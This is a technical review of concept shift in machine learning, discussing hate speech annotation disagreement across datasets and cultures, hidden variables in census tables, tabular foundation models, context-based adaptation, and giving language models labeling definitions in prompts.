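| Wikipedia discussion pages | toxic | rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make a person leave the conversation |
| Twitter, random sample plus likely abuse | hateful | expressions of hatred, or attempts to humiliate or insult, based on attributes such as race, religion or gender |
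| Twitter, search for slurs and minority terms | sexist or racist | use of a sexist or racist slur, attacks on a minority, unjustified criticism of it, or defense of sexism or xenophobia |

A comment that calls another editor an idiot is toxic by Wikipedia's definition but neither hateful nor sexist by the others. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) mentions a still narrower dataset that covers only hate speech against foreigners and another limited to refugees and Muslims. Platforms write their own rules for enforcement. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), Meta prohibits direct attacks on people but not on ideas or institutions, so an insult to a religion's followers breaks its rule while an insult to the religion's doctrine may not.

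Annotation usually ends with a majority vote. Suppose 40% of a population would call a post hateful. A random panel of five would label it "hateful" about 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2%. Larger panels therefore give more stable labels, but the label "not hateful" leaves out the 40% who disagree.

Majority voting can also exaggerate or hide differences between communities. If 45% of one community and 55% of another find a post hateful, large panels from the two communities will give it opposite labels. If the shares are 55% and 95%, both panels will label it hateful.

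### Detectors tested on other datasets

Hate speech detectors usually do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes an experiment with four datasets in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, and another in which it fell by more than 30. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

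A hate speech detector may perform worse on a new dataset because the dataset defines hate speech differently. The mix of classes may also differ, the topics may be new, or the detector may rely on words that are less informative in the new data.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a multilingual language model trained on about 13,000 English tweets labeled offensive or not. The model's macro-F1 was 0.795 on tweets from the same collection and 0.431 on English tweets from another. Because both test sets were in English, the paper attributes the drop mainly to different annotation standards.

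The class proportions also changed. About a third of the tweets in the first collection were offensive, against 88% in the second. The detector caught 67.9% of the offensive tweets in the first collection and, judging by its score, correctly classified about 90% of the others. If it had kept both rates on the second collection, its macro-F1 would still have fallen to about 0.61. By this rough calculation, the change in class proportions alone accounts for about half of the drop.

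Labels from the second collection did not close the gap. When Ren and colleagues added half of that collection to the training data, the score on its remaining English tweets rose to at most 0.538, compared with 0.47 for labeling every tweet "offensive". If a different definition had been the main obstacle, about 2,800 English examples of it should have helped more. Inconsistent labels are another possible explanation. Ren and colleagues also counted every tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so even a tweet labeled only "fearful" counted. Their test therefore used a definition that neither group of annotators had been given.

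Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained an abuse detector on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. They reported the detection rate for each kind of abuse separately, which avoided the problem of class proportions. They then removed harmless comments about Wikipedia itself, such as discussions of page edits, from the training data and retrained the detector.

| Tweets labeled | Detected after training on all comments | Detected after removing Wikipedia topics |
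|---|---|---|
| abusive | 94% | 96% |
| hateful | 62% | 67% |
| racist | 35% | 40% |
| sexist | 26% | 30% |

Removing the irrelevant topics helped by only a few points, and increasing the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference. Detection rates varied by topic, but topics don't explain why the detector caught 94% of abusive tweets on general topics and only 29% of sexist tweets on the same broad group of topics.

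Keywords explain more of this. On a topic dominated by profanity, the detector caught at least 99% of the tweets in every abusive category but also flagged about three quarters of the few harmless ones. It had learned to associate swear words with abuse, but many sexist tweets contain none. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in later models, whose internal representations separate explicit hate from harmless text but group implicit hate with the harmless text.

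The definitions probably account for some of the missed tweets too. A politely worded claim that women don't understand football may be sexist but unlikely to drive anyone out of a conversation. By Wikipedia's definition, the detector would be correct not to flag it. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko did not have the tweets relabeled by that definition, so their results can't show how many misses are errors and how many reflect different labeling conventions.

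### What larger models change

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of very different sizes on the same datasets, so we can see how much the gap shrinks as models grow. The table gives AUCs, which don't depend on class proportions, for models tested on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Some models were trained on HateXplain itself and others on Measuring Hate Speech, a larger dataset with a broader definition of hate speech.

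| Model | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.787 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.921 | 0.826 | 0.095 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.925 | 0.832 | 0.093 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.928 | 0.836 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.071 |

The gap falls by about 40% between BERT, a small model from 2018, and the model with 4 billion parameters. It then shrinks slowly, and the last decrease comes partly from a lower score in the first column. We would expect this pattern if better pretraining fixed errors caused by unfamiliar language but not those caused by HateXplain's own labeling. The remaining gap is an upper estimate of the effect of definitions, because the models trained on HateXplain also learned its topics and vocabulary.

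Larger models did not always transfer better. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.924 on that dataset but averaged 0.658 on the other four, worse than BERT.

More varied training text gives a similar result. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained detectors on posts that a language model wrote in the voices of many personas, and the extra data improved most of the detectors. One still had an F1 of 70.9% on HateXplain, compared with 89.8% on a benchmark of machine-written posts. The benchmarks have different labeling schemes, which could explain the gap, but human posts may also be harder to classify.

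### The same posts in five countries

Researchers can separate differences in labeling conventions from differences in topic by having different people label the same posts. Lee, Jung and colleagues (*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, 2023) collected 1,580 English posts, 980 from an existing, largely American dataset and 600 from Reddit and YouTube users in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States labeled every post "hate" or "non-hate" after reading the same definition and examples. A majority vote decided each country's label.

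All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

These figures overstate the effect of culture, because any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree. Lee and colleagues estimated how often by repeatedly drawing two panels at random from all 25 annotators of a post. These panels agreed on about 81% of the posts, two points more than the average pair of countries. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often than the random panels, a gap far larger than chance would produce. Because the random panels mix people from several countries, two panels from one country might agree more than 81% of the time, so the effect of nationality may be larger than this comparison suggests.

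Singapore's labels differed most from the others, but its annotators were also recruited through a different platform from the rest and agreed least among themselves. Some of the difference may come from the platform.

The disagreements still limit what a shared classifier can do. Singapore and South Africa gave different labels to 26% of the posts, so for any classifier that uses only the text, the error rates against the two sets of labels must add up to at least 26 percentage points. This minimum would probably be lower with larger panels, which would remove some of the random variation, and on ordinary social media, where a smaller share of posts is potentially hateful.

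### Beliefs and identity

Annotators from the same country also differ. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were, and then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swear words but insulted no group, and five were harmless posts in African American English.

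Annotators who agreed more with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment toward minorities gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism (r = −0.57). Those who considered hate speech more harmful gave them higher ratings (r = 0.53). The annotators' race mattered less, with Black annotators rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59.

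In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations were weaker but mostly in the same direction. Conservative annotators also rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The two groups therefore differ in more than how easily they take offense, so moving a detector's threshold could not turn one group's labels into the other's, just as being more cautious overall would not turn the American blood pressure categories into the European ones.

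### Whose labels do models match?

Lee and colleagues tested five language models against each country's labels. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched 80.6% of the American labels, 79.7% of the British, 78.0% of both the Australian and the South African, and 74.7% of the Singaporean. Naming a country in the prompt made little difference. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels but 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so disagreement among Singapore's annotators doesn't explain the whole gap. The smaller models did about equally badly on every country's labels.

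These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may represent different views better. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) asked more recent models to judge tweets about the 2020 US election from the viewpoint of political personas, such as a conservative or a progressive. The larger models with explicit reasoning were more sensitive to ideological and cultural differences. But a model's ability to imitate several viewpoints doesn't determine which one it follows when the user specifies none.

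Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, in a small pilot study. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the study provides only slight evidence about whose judgments the detector reproduces.

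### When the standard changes

Definitions also change over time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) audits Twitter using tweets from September 21, 2022. Annotators labeled 540,000 of them according to the company's Hateful Conduct policy at the time. That policy explicitly banned deliberately calling transgender people by a former name or the wrong pronoun, but Twitter deleted the passage in April 2023. A tweet that did only this was a violation under the audit's standard, but the revised policy no longer listed it.

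The audit's label remains correct for 2022. A detector trained on it for the 2023 policy would learn a rule that the company had dropped, and more tweets from 2022 would not reveal the change. Measuring how many labels the revision affected would require relabeling the same tweets under the later policy, as pathologists did with the old prostate slides.

The accepted use of a word can also change while the definition of hate speech stays the same. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) describes a system that searched 62 million tweets for hate speech. Some of its errors involved slurs that the targeted community had reclaimed, including a slur for lesbians that some lesbians use for themselves. As this use spreads, the word becomes weaker evidence of hatred, much as fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis during the pandemic. A guideline that counts every use of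 a slur as sexist or racist, like the one for the third dataset in the table of definitions, then produces labels that are wrong by the newer standard.

Such changes don't reach everyone at once. In Sap and colleagues' second study, conservative annotators rated posts containing a reclaimed racial slur as significantly more racist than other annotators did. The text alone may not show whether the writer meant the slur as an insult or in its reclaimed sense.

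*HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which detectors' performance dropped sharply on posts written long before or after their training data. New topics and new slang probably cause much of that drop, and more recent pretraining text can help with both. *Hatevolution* (2025) tests 20 language models on hate speech from successive years. It aims to measure the combined effect of new topics, new slang and shifts in what people find offensive, so its design can't separate the effect of changed norms from that of unfamiliar words.

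### One correct label or several?

Researchers disagree about whether more careful annotation would settle such cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive projects, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive projects, in which annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey. They advise researchers to choose one and document the choice. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) explains that a company that moderates content would normally want a prescriptive dataset.

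This advice leaves open whether there is a correct way to apply "hateful" that a good guideline would capture. A serious case can be made that there is, because many disagreements come from misreading a post. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts that annotators from different countries labeled differently, and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm. An annotator who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighborhood may miss a racist joke about it, and would probably change the label after learning this.

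Although Sap and colleagues consider toxicity subjective, their results can also support the view that some annotators are better judges than others, and that a majority vote among poor judges gives a wrong answer. People who deny racial inequality rate anti-Black posts as less racist, but that is hardly a reason to think the posts are less racist in their community.

The opposing argument is that labels can differ because the definitions do. A law against incitement, a platform's rules and Wikipedia's toxicity guideline have different purposes, so the same post can reasonably get different labels under each. Some definitions also refer to people's reactions, such as whether a comment would make a person leave a conversation. That depends on who is taking part, so the correct label can differ between two forums.

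Majority voting is also a poor way to find a single correct label if the people best placed to recognize an insult are a minority of the annotators. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 13% of the annotators were Black. Black annotators would form a majority in about 2% of five-person panels drawn at random from such a pool. Sap and colleagues call majority-vote labels inadequate and suggest modeling how ratings vary between individuals or groups.

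For a developer, the second view describes existing data better, whichever view is right about morality. Even if there is one true standard of hatefulness, and some datasets and some countries' annotators depart from it, their labels still follow different rules. A detector trained on one set of labels and tested on another therefore faces concept shift.

The two views differ more in what they recommend for new data. If there is one correct label, disagreement is error, and the remedy is better guidelines, more context and trained annotators. Training can work, as it did for the pathologists who graded prostate images before and after a teaching session. Adding annotators helps only if their errors are random. If most people in the pool share a belief that lowers their ratings of anti-Black posts, a larger panel will more consistently give the same wrong label.

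If a post has several legitimate labels, a developer should keep each annotator's answer and record the community or rule behind it. Adding more posts with only a majority label would teach the model an average of different conventions. A smaller set of labels from the community where the detector will be used would be more useful.

Varied text is useful under either view, because a model that recognizes more slang and sarcasm will make fewer mistakes under any definition. *DefVerify* (2024) cites a study in which detectors trained on a combination of datasets transferred best. These detectors have seen more kinds of abuse than those trained on a single dataset, but combining the datasets doesn't resolve the conflicts between their labels.

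## Hidden variables: tables, and what unlabeled context can reveal

Whether a comment is hateful depends partly on who judges it, but p(y|x) can change even when the label is a plain fact, such as whether a household receives food stamps (a US benefit that helps people with low incomes buy groceries). Two households in different states can have identical rows in a census table, yet only one may receive food stamps, because the table lacks a factor that affects the outcome.

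### The missing column

Reddy and colleagues use food stamps as an example because each state has its own eligibility rules. Suppose a row describes a family of three that earns $3,000 a month, and the income limit is $2,800 in State A and $3,500 in State B. The family is eligible only in State B. If 80% of eligible families apply, p(food stamps | row) is 0 in State A and 0.8 in State B.

A hidden variable can also vary from row to row, like the job lengths in the computer cluster example. If both states have the higher limit but refuse families with large savings, and the table does not record savings, the probability is lower in the state where more of these families have large savings.

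Some hidden variables also affect the recorded columns. A state's economic policy may influence both what families earn and who gets the benefit. Then p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once, and no formula for a single kind of shift is enough.

Recording more columns can help, even columns that don't cause the outcome. Reddy and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, on several public tables. With only the columns that clearly cause the outcome, its average accuracy was 81.2% in the source domains and 69.9% in new ones. With all the columns, it was 85.2% and 77.0%, so the gap shrank from 11.3 points to 8.2. They attribute this to the extra columns containing information about the missing variables. They also argue that no finite set of columns removes the ambiguity completely.

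### How often the labeling function changes in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured which kinds of shift occur in real tables. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five datasets, 169 source-target pairs, and 86,000 model configurations. Changes in p(y|x) were the most common. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that conclusions about which methods work can fail when p(y|x) changes.

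WhyShift compared 22 methods and found that those designed to be robust did not consistently improve results on the target. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost did better, but they also lost accuracy between source and target. The revised version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined methods that train for the worst case among distributions near the source. Their performance depended more on the choice of underlying model and its settings than on the range of distributions they guarded against.

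Five datasets can't establish how common concept shift is in tables generally. The paper's term "Y|X-shift" also covers changes in p(y|x) that class proportions alone would explain, so the count may include some label shift. Still, the result makes sense for tables, because a row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income or insurance, whereas most people would label the same photograph the same way.

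### 7,650 pairs of states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested whether a pretrained language model can make up for the missing columns. They used US census data to predict three things:

- whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year
- whether a person aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year ago
- whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance

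Each of 51 state-level domains served as the source for each of the other 50, giving 2,550 source-target pairs per question and 7,650 in all. For every pair, the researchers trained on 20,000 rows from the source and tested on 20,000 from the target. They compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations.

The first step was to check what kind of shift occurred between the states. The method compares a model's errors in two states on the kinds of rows that occur in both. Any difference in those errors must come from a change in p(y|x), and the method attributes the rest of the performance loss to a change in p(x). Most of the loss between states came from p(y|x).

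To bring in pretrained knowledge, Zeng and colleagues turned each row into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", preceded by a description of the task. A 7-billion-parameter language model converted this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network learned to predict the label from the embedding. To adapt to the target, they continued training the small network on 32 labeled target rows and left the language model unchanged.

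The table shows how often this approach had the highest macro-F1 of all the methods. It counts only the pairs where the winner beat the runner-up by more than one point.

| Question | Embeddings, no adaptation | Embeddings, adapted on 32 target rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Without adaptation, the embeddings did not help consistently. On the 500 pairs per question where p(y|x) changed most, they raised the small network's average score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for address but lowered it for public insurance, compared with the same kind of network trained on the ordinary columns.

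The 32 labeled rows then raised the insurance score by 5.4 points on those 500 pairs, putting it 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. These target labels helped more where the labeling function had changed more. The average gain was 1.2 points over all 2,550 insurance pairs and 5.8 points on the 100 pairs with the largest changes.

The method used to adapt the network made little difference. Updating all its weights gave about the same result as updating a small set of added ones. The only clear exception was one method that did several points worse on insurance.

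The unadapted models had more help than the comparison makes it seem, because they also used target labels. Zeng and colleagues chose every method's training settings by testing on 32 labeled rows from the target, split equally among the classes. Adapted models used another 32 for adaptation, or 64 in total. In a fairer test, the researchers gave both versions 64 rows. Using half for adaptation still beat using all of them to choose settings, clearly for address and insurance but only slightly for income.

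### What the language model contributed

Zeng and colleagues conjecture that embeddings reduce λ, the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve across both domains. But an embedding depends only on the row, so identical rows from two states have identical embeddings. Embeddings therefore don't change the part of λ that comes from conflicting labels on such rows.

The language model has seen words such as "occupation" and "nurse" in many contexts, so it can also place similar jobs close together in its representation, even when the source has few examples of one of them. A network that starts from this representation may need fewer labels to learn how the target differs. The 64 edited photographs in the hair-color experiment helped in a similar way, although the labeling rule had not changed there.

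Zeng and colleagues also gave the network information about each state. They embedded a Wikipedia passage about the state's economy, or a background text written by GPT-4, and attached the embedding to every row from that state. Rows that were identical across two states then differ, so one network could in principle treat them differently. With adaptation, the Wikipedia text added 1.4 points on average for insurance but lowered performance for address.

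This is probably because each network trained on a single source state, which made the passage as uninformative as a country column in a dataset where every record is American. Training on many states at once could let the network learn how a state's economy affects the label, but this study did not test that.

### Models pretrained on millions of tables

Varied pretraining can also include varied labeling functions. Developers train tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL on millions of synthetic tables, each produced by a different random process. To use one, a developer supplies labeled rows as context together with the rows to predict, and the model returns its predictions without further training. The model approximates

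p(y | x, context) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | context) dθ

where θ is a process that could have generated the table. The formula weights each process by how well it fits the labeled rows and then averages their predictions. The context determines which labeling function the model applies, so if the labeled rows come from State A, the predictions for State B will follow State A's rule.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) observe that the labeled rows and the rows to predict in the synthetic tables come from the same process, so the model is never trained on a mismatch between them. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn had seen the consequence in small transformers, which gave worse answers with more examples when the examples followed one rule and the question another.

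Newer models of this type don't appear to have closed the gap. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores within and between three US states. TabPFN-3.5 averaged 79.79 when source and target were the same state and 78.25 when they were different, compared with 79.64 and 78.15 for an older TabPFN. The gap varied widely between pairs of states. The newer model scored 5.2 points lower in Massachusetts with Arizona as the source than with Massachusetts itself, but 1.8 points higher in Michigan with Massachusetts as the source than with Michigan itself. The states also differ in their inputs, so these figures don't measure concept shift alone.

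*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates nine models on three datasets from Gardner and colleagues' TableShift benchmark. It describes the datasets as examples of label, socioeconomic and geographic shift. Socioeconomic and geographic shift are defined by what differs between the domains, and either could occur with or without a change in p(y|x).

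Two models include shifts in their pretraining. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) generated synthetic tables in which the relationships between variables change gradually over time, and gave every row a time index. On 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, the resulting model averaged 74.4% accuracy, against 68.8% for the strongest competitor.

This pretraining helps with some concept shift, because the labeled rows come from several periods. If the food stamp limit rises by $50 every year, those rows show the trend, and a model trained on trends can extend it to next year. It can't predict a committee's sudden decision to lower the hypertension threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tried the same model on 14 other datasets, where it lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 points on average. Many of those shifts, such as the one from photographs to paintings,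 are not changes over time.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, mix rows from up to four related domains in half of their synthetic tables, without marking each row's domain. The domains differ in their class proportions, their inputs, the way each class looks, or the mechanism behind some variable other than the label. The researchers never directly change the mechanism that produces the label, so pretraining doesn't include the case where two domains apply different rules to the same facts. Their model had the best average rank on all 11 of their benchmark collections, but like the others, it needs labeled rows as context.

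### A batch of unlabeled inputs

A developer without target labels often has plenty of unlabeled inputs from the target domain. A batch of these inputs can reveal which domain they come from, even when a single input does not.

In the earlier example with different distributions, 10% of Boston's patients and 2% of Madrid's had a systolic average of 130 to 134, while 5% of Boston's and 8% of Madrid's had an average of 135 to 139. A patient with an average of 132 could come from either city, but a batch of 100 patients would include about ten in the lower band if it came from Boston and about two if it came from Madrid. A typical batch of 100 from Boston is roughly 7,000 times as probable under Boston's distribution as under Madrid's, and a typical batch from Madrid is about 300 times as probable under Madrid's distribution as under Boston's.

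If a classifier has learned both rules from labeled records and receives such a batch with each reading, it can apply the right rule nearly every time. Its errors in the two cities can then add up to almost zero instead of at least 7%. The lower bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that the predictor receives only the input.

Müller and colleagues build such a classifier from two networks. The first, a set encoder, turns a group of inputs into a short list of numbers that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, for instance by processing each input separately and averaging the results. The second predicts an input's label from the input and this list. They train both networks on labeled data from several domains, pairing each labeled input with a group of other inputs from its own domain. When using the classifier, the developer gives it a group of unlabeled inputs from the target.

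Averaging a group of inputs may blur a detail that only one of them contains. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, therefore use a transformer that receives the earlier inputs themselves. During training, it processes a sequence of inputs from one domain and predicts the label of each from that input and all the inputs before it. At test time, it receives unlabeled inputs from the new domain one at a time, and each prediction can draw on all the previous inputs. For the first input, which has no context, the method behaves like an ordinary model trained on the pooled domains.

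### Two conditions

Müller and colleagues prove that a batch can improve the prediction only if both of these conditions hold, where X is the input, Y its label, E its domain and S the batch:

- The batch must carry information about the domain beyond what the single input carries: I(E; S | X) > 0.
- The domain must matter for the label once the input is known: I(Y; E | X) > 0.

The conditional mutual information I(A; B | X) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B when X is already known. It is zero if A doesn't help.

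Both conditions are necessary because the batch can help only by way of the domain. If a doctor already knows a patient's reading and the clinic's guideline, the readings of other patients add nothing to the diagnosis. The information that the batch adds about the label therefore can't exceed either of the two quantities:

I(Y; S | X) ≤ min { I(E; S | X), I(Y; E | X) }

Under covariate shift, the labeling function is the same in every domain, so the second condition fails by definition. A batch may then reveal the domain perfectly without improving the best possible prediction.

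If the batch identifies the domain completely, the second condition is also sufficient. Otherwise the two conditions may not be enough. Suppose four clinics see the same kind of patients. Boston and Chicago use the American guideline, and Madrid and Seville use the European one. The monitors in Boston and Madrid display only even numbers. A batch shows which kind of monitor the clinic has and so narrows the four clinics to two, but one of the two always follows the American guideline and the other the European. The batch reveals something about the domain, and the domain matters for the label, but the batch still doesn't help with the diagnosis.

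Gupta and colleagues' theorem has similar requirements. They assume that the context eventually reveals everything about the domain that affects the label. They then prove that, with a long enough context, their method predicts as well as a model that knows the domain, and that it beats the pooled model if I(Y; E | X) is above zero.

### Handwriting, tumors and bicycles

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on four image collections, always on domains that were absent from training. These are the average accuracies for different numbers of unlabeled context images:

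| Task | Domains | Pooled model | No context | 25 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and letters | writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Rotated digits | angles of rotation | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Tumors in tissue images | hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Small photographs with image corruptions | types of corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

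The handwriting result is the clearest evidence that unlabeled context can resolve an ambiguity. Some people's 1 looks like other people's l, so the right label for a shape can depend on the writer. A model can learn something about that writer's habits from 25 other characters. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same method on sequences that mixed several writers, accuracy with 25 images was only 81.1%. Accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.0% with the pooled model to 70.6% with 50 or more context images.

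On the tumor images, the method far outperformed the pooled model before receiving any context, and adding context slightly lowered its accuracy. Mixing hospitals in the training sequences made almost no difference. Gupta and colleagues think that training with context produced better image features. The gain did not come from recognizing the hospital, so the result is poor evidence that a batch can identify a hospital's labeling convention.

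Müller and colleagues looked for cases that violate their conditions and found two in which context gave no benefit. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single image was enough to identify the domain, so the batch added nothing. In a collection of pictures of household and office objects, the batch helped identify the domain, but knowing the domain didn't help name the object.

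A batch can also help a developer detect a new domain. Müller and colleagues used images of digits in which the background color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The shape of the digit predicted the label 75% of the time in every domain. Any combination of color and shape can occur in every domain, so a developer can learn little about the domain from one image, but can see from a batch which colors usually go with which shapes.

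The researchers used this to switch between two models, one that relies on color and one that relies on shape alone. Choosing by batch gave 84.1% accuracy on the familiar domains and 73.1% on the new one. Choosing by single images gave 84.0% and 14.0%.

Detecting a new domain is easier than learning its rule. In another test, they trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in every season except winter. The set encoder distinguished winter batches from the others perfectly, whereas features of single inputs did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.58). But the squared error rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, about as much as for a model without context. The model could detect from the batch that winter was different, but it had no labeled winter days from which to learn how the cold affects rentals.

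### Two hospitals with the same patients

Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and identical mixes of patients, but their radiologists disagree about how dense a shadow must be to count as pneumonia. The second condition holds because the same X-ray can get different labels at the two hospitals. The first condition fails because every batch of X-rays is equally probable at both hospitals, so I(E; S | X) is zero for a batch of any size.

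The lower bound then applies again in full, because the X-ray and its batch can be treated as a single larger input that has the same distribution at both hospitals. If the radiologists label 15% of X-rays differently, any predictor's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 15 percentage points, regardless of batch size.

A monitor that doesn't use labels would miss the problem too. Nguyen and colleagues built one for tabular foundation models. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while still fitting some labeled source examples. These goals conflict if the batch resembles the source. Otherwise, the retrained model can meet both, and the monitor raises an alarm. Using the better of two models for each dataset, it caught at least 99% of harmful shifts on six of seven datasets.

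The monitor has a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If the inputs have the same distribution as the source and the developer fixes the settings in advance, the probability of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm rate and K is the number of calibration rounds. With the paper's values of 5% and 50 rounds, this is about 7%. The guarantee depends only on the inputs, so it also covers a table with identical patients and different conventions. On such a table, the monitor would raise no alarm at least 93% of the time, even if half of the model's labels were wrong. The paper lists concept shift as outside its scope.

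Hospitals differ in their patients and scanners, but a batch of unlabeled X-rays tends to add little information about which hospital they came from if that hospital was in the training data. Rafferty and Rajan's network could nearly always identify the source of a single image.

The model has to infer a new hospital's labeling convention from the hospital's resemblance to known ones. It might apply Boston's convention because the new hospital's patients resemble Boston's. That works only if hospitals with similar patients also have similar conventions, and a model trained on four collections has four examples from which to learn whether they do. Radiologists' labeling habits probably depend more on where they trained than on their patients' ages.

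Unlabeled rows may reveal some hidden variables in tables. Families' savings are probably related to their jobs, ages and housing, so a few thousand unlabeled rows from a new state could indicate how common large savings are there. A model trained on labeled rows from many states could learn to use this information. The state's income limit is harder to infer, because two states with the same mix of families can set different limits, and their unlabeled rows would then be indistinguishable.

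## Telling a language model which convention applies

If two hospitals have the same patients and scanners, a model cannot tell from a batch of X-rays which hospital's convention applies, but one sentence from a radiologist could provide that information. A developer can give it to a language model by putting a written definition or a few labeled examples in the prompt. "134/76, diagnose hypertension from 130/80" and "134/76, diagnose hypertension from 140/90" are different inputs, so the lower bound on a shared classifier's errors no longer applies to them.

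However, pretraining has already given the model a notion of most categories. If a user asks it to find hate speech without defining the term, it will still label every post. A definition in the prompt therefore has to override the rule the model would otherwise use.

### How much evidence it takes

An idealized model would weigh every rule that might apply by how well it fits the prompt, much as a tabular foundation model does with its labeled rows. The pretrained notion is the weight each rule has before the prompt adds anything. In the earlier example, a learner that gave the American and European hypertension rules equal weight needed only one Madrid record of 134/76 with "no hypertension" to raise the European rule to 90%. With the same rate of clerical errors, a model that starts with the European rule at 5% needs more of them:

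| Madrid records of this kind in the prompt | Weight of the European rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 97% |

If the European rule had a prior probability of one in a million, it would take seven such records to make it the more probable rule. If its prior probability were zero, no number of records would be enough. A written definition can have the same effect as these records in one step, if the model can interpret it and gives it enough weight. Real language models don't compute these probabilities, so only experiments can show how much a prompt changes their predictions.

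### Notions of toxicity

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured the notion of toxicity that language models acquire in pretraining. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and calculated how closely each answer matched the definition behind each of six toxicity datasets. Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset). The ability to reproduce a dataset's texts from memory was not associated with higher accuracy.

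Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all prompts with definitions, examples or automatic refinements, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made without help. They corrected about half of their moderate-confidence errors, but only 20.8% of those with more than 90% confidence.

These figures probably understate how well the models followed the definitions, because any disagreement with the dataset's label counts as an error. Some annotators will have mislabeled posts by their own standard, and a model that applied the definition perfectly would still disagree with those labels.

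Giving the models a definition from the wrong dataset changed how many posts they flagged. With narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, the share they flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points below the true share, and with broad definitions it was 9 to 13 points above. Their average stated confidence was between 85% and 91% under every definition, right or wrong, and 87% with no definition. So a developer who pastes the wrong country's guideline into the prompt can't expect the model's confidence to reveal the mistake.

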